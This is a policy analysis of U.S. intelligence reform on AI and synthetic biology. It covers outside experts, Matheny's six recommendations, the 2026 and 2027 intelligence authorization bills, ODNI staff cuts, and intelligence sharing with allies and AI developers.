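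An agency that wants industry experts would therefore do well to choose people who have worked with several companies, and to put them on a panel with academics and retired staff. Many academics depend on AI companies for research money or computing time, so they aren't automatically neutral. The drug committees are also an easier case, because members vote in public and a drug's later record shows who was right. No comparable study covers advice to intelligence agencies, where the votes, the evidence and often the correct answers are secret.

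### Asking without sharing secrets

The simplest way for agencies to consult outside specialists is to contact them directly. Intelligence Community Directive 205, which ODNI issued in July 2008, instructs analysts to know the leading experts in their subjects and seek out their views. It lists academics, companies, think tanks, national laboratories and local governments as suitable contacts. One aim is to expose analysts to people who don't share the agencies' assumptions.

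The directive leaves each agency and office to carry it out, and an analyst told Vogel and Knight that it was "pretty much an unfunded mandate". Few offices did much with it, partly because analysts had to find an academic and then justify the choice. Arranging an hour-long conversation can therefore take far more than an hour. But the specialist needs no clearance, so this is the only route open to nearly all the foreign researchers whom the other routes exclude.

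An uncleared specialist can explain how hard it is to make a certain enzyme, whether a published result looks right, or which laboratory in a country does the best work, but can't assess an informant's classified account. Asking a question may also reveal what an analyst is investigating, since a virologist asked about one obscure strain will wonder why. The analyst can hide the real interest among several broader questions, but the answers will then be less specific.

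Government agencies can build longer relationships with outside specialists by funding open research. The University of California, Berkeley, does no classified work, but the National Security Agency has funded researchers there for years. One collaboration involved Spark, free software for analysing very large datasets. The agency learned about the technology early, a substantial company grew out of it, and the professors could publish everything. The National Academies committee considered this a good model because most research needs no secrecy until somebody turns it into a tool for spying.

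The 2027 intelligence bill would have the NSA's AI security centre offer a test-bed where company and university researchers could study the security of AI models, including unreleased ones. But it would also stop ODNI from using its central account to support joint analysis by nonprofits that take money from foreign governments. The Senate Intelligence Committee exempts only funding from America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The aim is presumably to prevent foreign influence, but a disease research institute could lose this support for accepting a grant from Germany or Japan.

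## Which intelligence reforms were proposed, and which happened?

Outside specialists are of little use to an agency that has no questions for them, or no office to act on their answers. In 2023 Matheny proposed six changes that would help with both. He wanted the intelligence agencies to:

1. give AI and synthetic biology a higher priority
2. write a strategy for science and technology intelligence, meaning collection and analysis on the technical capabilities of foreign actors
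3. form partnerships with universities and companies, and find hundreds of experts who could get clearances
4. produce national estimates and net assessments of both technologies
5. share classified technical intelligence with more allies
6. disclose authoritarian governments' violations of treaties and norms on technology.

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted parts of this list and was considering more. Meanwhile, ODNI, which would have to organise most of the reforms, had lost a large share of its staff.

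### The same advice from several directions

Much of Matheny's list had been proposed before. In September 2020 the House Intelligence Committee published a redacted review of how well the agencies understood China. It found that they had not adapted enough to China's rise or to changes in technology, and proposed that outsiders review how they handle open-source intelligence, which draws on public information. The 2022 National Academies committee discussed earlier thought the agencies made poor use of outside research. It wanted a chief technology and innovation officer for the whole intelligence community, because no one person was responsible for fixing this.

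The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed a new open-source intelligence organisation in 2022 and returned to intelligence reform in a 2025 memo. In April 2025 the biotechnology commission proposed a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, because many departments deal with biotechnology and none is in charge. The office would coordinate policy rather than collect intelligence, but it would have reason to request intelligence about foreign laboratories.

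These groups had different politics and interests. Schmidt's organisation is close to the technology industry, and the House review came from a committee under Democratic control. Their agreement is some evidence that the diagnosis was right, though they also read one another's work and consulted many of the same people. Zegart found similar agreement among the studies of the 1990s, but most of that advice led to nothing.

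### From a bill to a working office

Congress gives the agencies most of their instructions through an annual intelligence authorization act, which usually passes as part of the larger defence bill. The 2026 act became law in December 2025 as Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

The 2027 act was close to passing a year later. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its version by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, and its House counterpart approved another in July. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence act as one of its nine divisions, but the bill was not yet law on 9 December.

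The committees' versions are therefore still proposals, and negotiators often drop proposals. Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported that negotiators had removed provisions for sharing more intelligence with Israel. The Senate's intelligence bill had a long section on the same subject. A year earlier, the final 2026 act omitted major reforms of open-source intelligence that the House version had included, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*.

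Agencies can also ignore a law. The 2025 act required the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later, the Senate Intelligence Committee and its House counterpart complained that the group didn't exist and that the agencies had not responded to repeated questions about it. The committees gave officials another 30 days. A section on biotechnology in an act is therefore weak evidence that anybody is doing the work.

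Each act comes with a classified spending schedule that has the force of law and a classified annex of detailed directions, so Congress may have ordered more on AI or biology than the public text contains. The President asked for $81.9 billion for national intelligence programmes in 2027, but outsiders can't see what share would go to either technology. Even the committees have trouble tracking the money. According to Federal News Network, the House bill describes a "significant" amount of intelligence money as missing from the budget documents that agencies send to Congress.

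### Priorities and the missing strategy

Matheny named three tools for raising the priority of AI and synthetic biology: the National Intelligence Priorities Framework; Key Intelligence Questions, which set out what the agencies most need to find out; and Collection Emphasis Memos, which direct collectors towards a subject. All three matter because collectors can't tell from a high rank for "AI in China" that they should find out how many chips DeepSeek has and who sold them.

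All three are also secret. The public signs described earlier suggest that AI has risen and synthetic biology has not, at least by much. But Congress's 2026 act has six sections on biotechnology and only four on AI. The biotechnology sections cover senior officials for the field, recruiting biotechnology talent and sharing intelligence on foreign threats, among other things. This tempers the impression left by the single bullet point in the 2026 threat assessment, though it is evidence of legislators' priorities rather than analysts' work.

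For the strategy, Matheny suggested starting with a survey asking the departments of Commerce, Treasury and State, the federal science agencies and some allies what technical intelligence they needed and couldn't get. The survey would have been inexpensive, and it would have given analysts the grounds they need under ODNI's rules to propose subjects that nobody had yet asked about. There is no public sign that ODNI carried it out.

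ODNI published a National Intelligence Strategy in August 2023, which promised more partnerships outside government, and a strategy for open-source intelligence in March 2024. Neither was the plan Matheny wanted, which included more collection on particular companies and institutes. The U.S. Congress came closer in the 2026 act. One section covers a strategy for coordinating and sharing intelligence about emerging technologies, and another covers a strategy for addressing gaps in what the agencies know about China's investment in biotechnology of American origin. Both are narrower than Matheny's plan, because the first deals with coordination and sharing rather than more collection, and the second concerns only one country.

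The House committee has made another attempt at open-source reform in its 2027 bill, which would require ODNI to tell Congress how much each agency spends on open-source work and how many people do it. Congress could use these figures to check the complaint that agencies neglect public information, which now rests mostly on what former officials say.

A section of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) could do more for technology intelligence than any strategy, because it would create regular demand for it. At least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of American model weights, advanced chips or chip-making equipment, the Director of National Intelligence would have to send the President and Congress a risk assessment. The committee wants each assessment to cover the buyer's dealings with countries such as China,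 the strength of the recipient country's own export controls, and the consequences if the technology were passed on. Analysts would need to know the foreign companies involved to write these assessments.

It would also take a lot of work. If the section applied to every licence, routine sales to friendly countries would wait three months for a report, and the analysts might spend their time on paperwork. Applying the section only to sales above a certain size or to certain destinations would keep most of the benefit.

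### Estimates, comparisons and forecasts

The 2026 act provides for a National Intelligence Estimate on China's advances in biotechnology. These estimates are the intelligence agencies' most formal joint judgements. They are normally classified, so the public can't tell whether analysts have finished this one, or how good it is.

Matheny had asked for broader estimates that would cover global trends in both technologies, including foreign companies, their supply chains and talent, and the risk of accidents as well as deliberate misuse. An estimate about China would miss a company like Tern, the invented firm in Singapore, until a Chinese firm bought its enzyme. The act also has no matching section for AI. Its four AI sections cover security guidance and the agencies' own use of AI, including a ban on DeepSeek on their systems.

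The Senate's 2027 bill leans the same way. Of the 11 sections in its AI chapter, seven cover the agencies' own use of AI or the safety of their systems, such as labelling AI output that helps to choose military targets. These are sensible things to regulate, but regulating them would not help an analyst judge how good a foreign model is.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had compared American and rival military power since 1973, but in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it in a different form. In AI, the closest public substitute was CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models, until officials stopped CAISI from publishing them.

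In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard also dismissed the acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council, Mike Collins, and his deputy. The council writes national intelligence estimates. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. The dismissals came shortly after the release of a council memo that contradicted the President's claim that the Venezuelan government controlled a criminal gang. Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could have made an analyst writing an estimate on American and Chinese AI more wary of contradicting the President.

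### The partnerships that came and went

On partnerships, Congress has been building and demolishing at once.

The 2026 act terminated ODNI's Office of Engagement, which was meant to coordinate the agencies' contacts with companies, universities and other outsiders. Congress authorised an Intelligence Community Innovation Unit in the 2024 act to help agencies adopt commercial technology, but the Senate Intelligence Committee now proposes to close it within 90 days of its bill becoming law. The Innovation Unit would be the smaller loss for Matheny's purposes, since buying a company's software is a different job from assessing what a foreign company can do, although people who buy technology do learn who is good at making it.

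The same bill would give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence and threat information with AI developers. If, for example, the NSA learned that a foreign service was trying to copy an American model through disguised accounts, it would generally remove anything that would reveal its source, lower the classification if it could, and pass the rest to the developer's cleared staff. The developer could use the information only to stop foreign abuse of its systems, and anything it told the government in return would be exempt from public release. The bill would bar the NSA from using the programme to set AI standards and from excluding a company because of its political views.

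That last clause could matter to Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. But the pilot is open only to American developers and operators that already serve an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A company that lost its government contracts would also lose the warnings, even though foreign spies would be just as interested in its models. Basing eligibility on the importance of the model would make more sense than basing it on who the company's customers are.

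The timetable is slow. The NSA would have 180 days to start the three-year pilot and would report on the results 90 days before it ended. If Congress passed the section in December 2026, its report might arrive in the spring of 2030. If the world's chip capacity doubled every nine months, it would grow 16-fold during the pilot. The CIA was already briefing three leading developers in 2026, which suggests that much of this sharing doesn't need a new law.

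Outside researchers would get subsidised access to the bill's test-bed, where they could examine the security of AI models. The NSA could restrict what they publish only to protect classified or proprietary information, and developers would have to consent to the use of their models. The bill also tells the NSA to rely where it can on resources provided under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. That instruction is already partly out of date, because President Trump revoked it 16 months before the committee approved the bill, though the research-computing pilot that the order launched has continued.

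In its report on the bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee went further towards Matheny's cleared experts. It argued that faster clearances, or one-time permission to see particular secrets, would greatly improve the government's ability to spot foreign threats involving commercial AI. It told ODNI's counterintelligence centre and the FBI to write a strategy for exchanging information with developers and with academic and nonprofit researchers. The strategy would cover more people than the NSA pilot. But a direction in a committee report is easier to neglect than a statute, and even a statute can be neglected, as happened with the Ukraine group.

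The House bill is more cautious. According to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), it includes more money for agencies to use frontier models, a larger role for the NSA's AI centre and stronger requirements to share information on AI threats. It would also write into law the post of chief AI officer for the intelligence community, a narrower version of the role the National Academies had proposed. Avril Haines, President Biden's intelligence director, had appointed such an officer, but Federal News Network reported that it was unclear whether anyone still held the post. The Senate's bill would give the officer several new duties, including a review of how agencies test their AI.

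But the House bill would also cut off intelligence funding for national laboratories that admit people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and for universities with ties to certain Chinese organisations. Espionage at American laboratories is real, so the aim is reasonable. A blanket rule would do harm, though, because the laboratories employ many of the government's best scientists, who work with foreign colleagues. An agency that stops funding a university may also lose its easiest way to reach people who know which Chinese researchers are good.

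None of these measures would create an equivalent of the NSA's AI pilot for synthetic biology, so a DNA supplier that noticed a worrying pattern of foreign orders would have no such programme to join. The Senate bill's section on "biological intelligence" covers information about pathogens from sources such as genetic sequencing and environmental samples. It would require ODNI to send anonymised data to the agencies that need it, agree on common formats within a year, and prioritise tools that detect dangerous pathogens early and help trace their origin. It would also require officials to collect as little genetic information about Americans as possible.

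This would address part of Matheny's problem with signatures. An engineered virus may carry traces of how it was made, even if the laboratory looked ordinary from outside. But investigators can find those traces only once the pathogen is somewhere it can be sampled. The section does little to reveal what a foreign company or institute can build.

### Allies and disclosures

Matheny wanted a framework for sharing classified technical intelligence with the other Five Eyes countries and with France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. These countries have technology worth knowing about. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

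The Senate's bill has a section on intelligence cooperation in the Indo-Pacific with allies such as Japan, South Korea and the Philippines and partners such as India. Its priorities are mostly military: warning of attack, monitoring the seas and skies, and joint planning for regional crises. The section would improve relations with two of the countries on Matheny's longer list, but it has no provisions specific to AI or biology. Secret agreements may cover those fields, but no public framework like the one Matheny described exists.

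Relations with some of these allies have also cooled. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans and sometimes withheld information. A formal framework wouldn't help much if the partners doubted how Washington would use their information.

His last proposal was a plan for publicising violations. Officials would weigh the value of each disclosure against the risk to the source, and use unclassified evidence where they could. The best-known precedent came a year before he spoke, when the United States published intelligence about Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. The disclosures made Russia's pretexts much harder to believe, though they didn't prevent the war.

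In August 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee publicly stated that China and Russia had both carried out nuclear tests with an explosive yield since signing the test ban treaty in 1996, and that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had detected a Chinese test on 22 June 2020. The committee could give a date and a place because explosions produce seismic waves. The State Department has said for several years in its yearly arms control reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, but it has given the public very little evidence. Publishing more might expose an informant, who may be the only source.

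Disclosures about biology have otherwise come one at a time, often because Congress insisted. Three weeks after Matheny's testimony, President Biden signed a law requiring ODNI to declassify information on possible links between a laboratory in Wuhan and the origin of COVID-19. ODNI released a short report that June. Congress was evidently not satisfied, because the 2026 act includes another section on declassifying intelligence about the pandemic. In April 2026, the White House accused groups in China of copying American AI models, which was roughly the kind of disclosure Matheny wanted, though there is no public sign that it was part of a strategy.

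### Should ODNI be smaller?

In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she would cut ODNI's staff by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. She folded the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which coordinated intelligence on weapons of mass destruction and biological threats, into other parts of the office. She also closed the Strategic Futures Group, which prepared *Global Trends*, a long-range public forecast that the National Intelligence Council had published about every four years since 1997.

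Congress had been moving in the same direction. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed capping ODNI at 650 people. The act that passed that December has a section on a plan for "optimized staffing" of the office. The committee's 2027 bill would cut further by repealing the laws that established ODNI's chief data officer and the council of national intelligence managers, who propose changes to intelligence priorities.

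There is a good case for a smaller ODNI. The office runs no spies or satellites, and the CIA's technology centre, the NSA's AI centre and the Energy Department's laboratories don't depend on it to do their work. Every coordinating office also sends the agencies requests that analysts spend time answering. A biologist who edits reports at headquarters might do more good writing them at the CIA. Some of the offices Congress created had few publicly visible results. Cotton and four Republican colleagues also argue that parts of the intelligence community had drifted into domestic matters, and that narrower jobs would keep them focused on foreign threats.

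The record on forecasting doesn't fully support either side. The 2008 edition of *Global Trends* described how a new respiratory virus might emerge, perhaps in China or Southeast Asia, and cause a pandemic. The forecast was good, but it did very little to prepare the government for 2020. Gabbard's office accused the Strategic Futures Group of pursuing a political agenda in its latest draft. ODNI hasn't published the draft, so outsiders can't check the accusation. If it was fair, appointing new editors would have been a milder remedy than closing the group.

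The argument against the cuts is that most of Matheny's recommendations require coordination across agencies. Only the Director of National Intelligence can change the common priorities. Somebody also has to reconcile the views of 18 agencies to produce an estimate, and decide what all of them may release under a framework for sharing with allies. Biology needs this coordination more than AI does, because its experts are scattered among the Army, the health agencies and the laboratories, and many lack clearances. The National Biotechnology Coordination Office might have provided some of it. In April 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill to create the office, but the biotechnology sections of the 2026 intelligence act did not include it.

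Congress has also kept giving ODNI work. The Senate's 2027 bill would require it to distribute biological data, strengthen cooperation with about a dozen countries, review AI in targeting, write rules for AI agents, report twice a year on new uses of AI, and assess AI exports before the Commerce Department licenses them. The office that Cotton's committee describes could not do all of this.

The bill repeals a number of reporting requirements that the committee considers unnecessary or outdated, which will free some time. Two of the reports covered staff exchanges with the private sector and intelligence jobs that people could do without access to secrets. Both would have helped Congress see whether the agencies were getting better at bringing in outsiders.

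A well-run ODNI half the size could probably do what Matheny asked if it kept the right parts. The public record doesn't show that anyone chose the cuts on that basis. They fell on biosecurity and long-range forecasting while AI and synthetic biology were becoming more important, and ODNI has not published an account of who took over the work. The work may be going well in secret, but the officials who made the cuts are responsible for showing that, at least to the committees.

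### The six recommendations in December 2026

| Recommendation | Public action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Higher priority | AI more prominent in the annual threat assessment; six biotechnology sections in the 2026 act | Likely for AI, doubtful for synthetic biology; the ranking is secret |
| Science and technology intelligence strategy | 2026 act covers narrower strategies on emerging technology and on Chinese investment in biotechnology | Partly in law; results not public |
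| Partnerships and cleared experts | CIA briefs three AI developers; Office of Engagement terminated; NSA pilot and test-bed in the Senate's 2027 bill | Some sharing under way; no known reserve of hundreds |
| National estimates and net assessments | 2026 act provides for an estimate on Chinese biotechnology; forecasting group closed | Partly in law; no public sign of the global assessments |
| Sharing with allies | Indo-Pacific section in the Senate's 2027 bill, with little on technology | No public framework |
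| Disclosing violations | Separate releases on COVID-19, nuclear tests and the copying of AI models | No public strategy |
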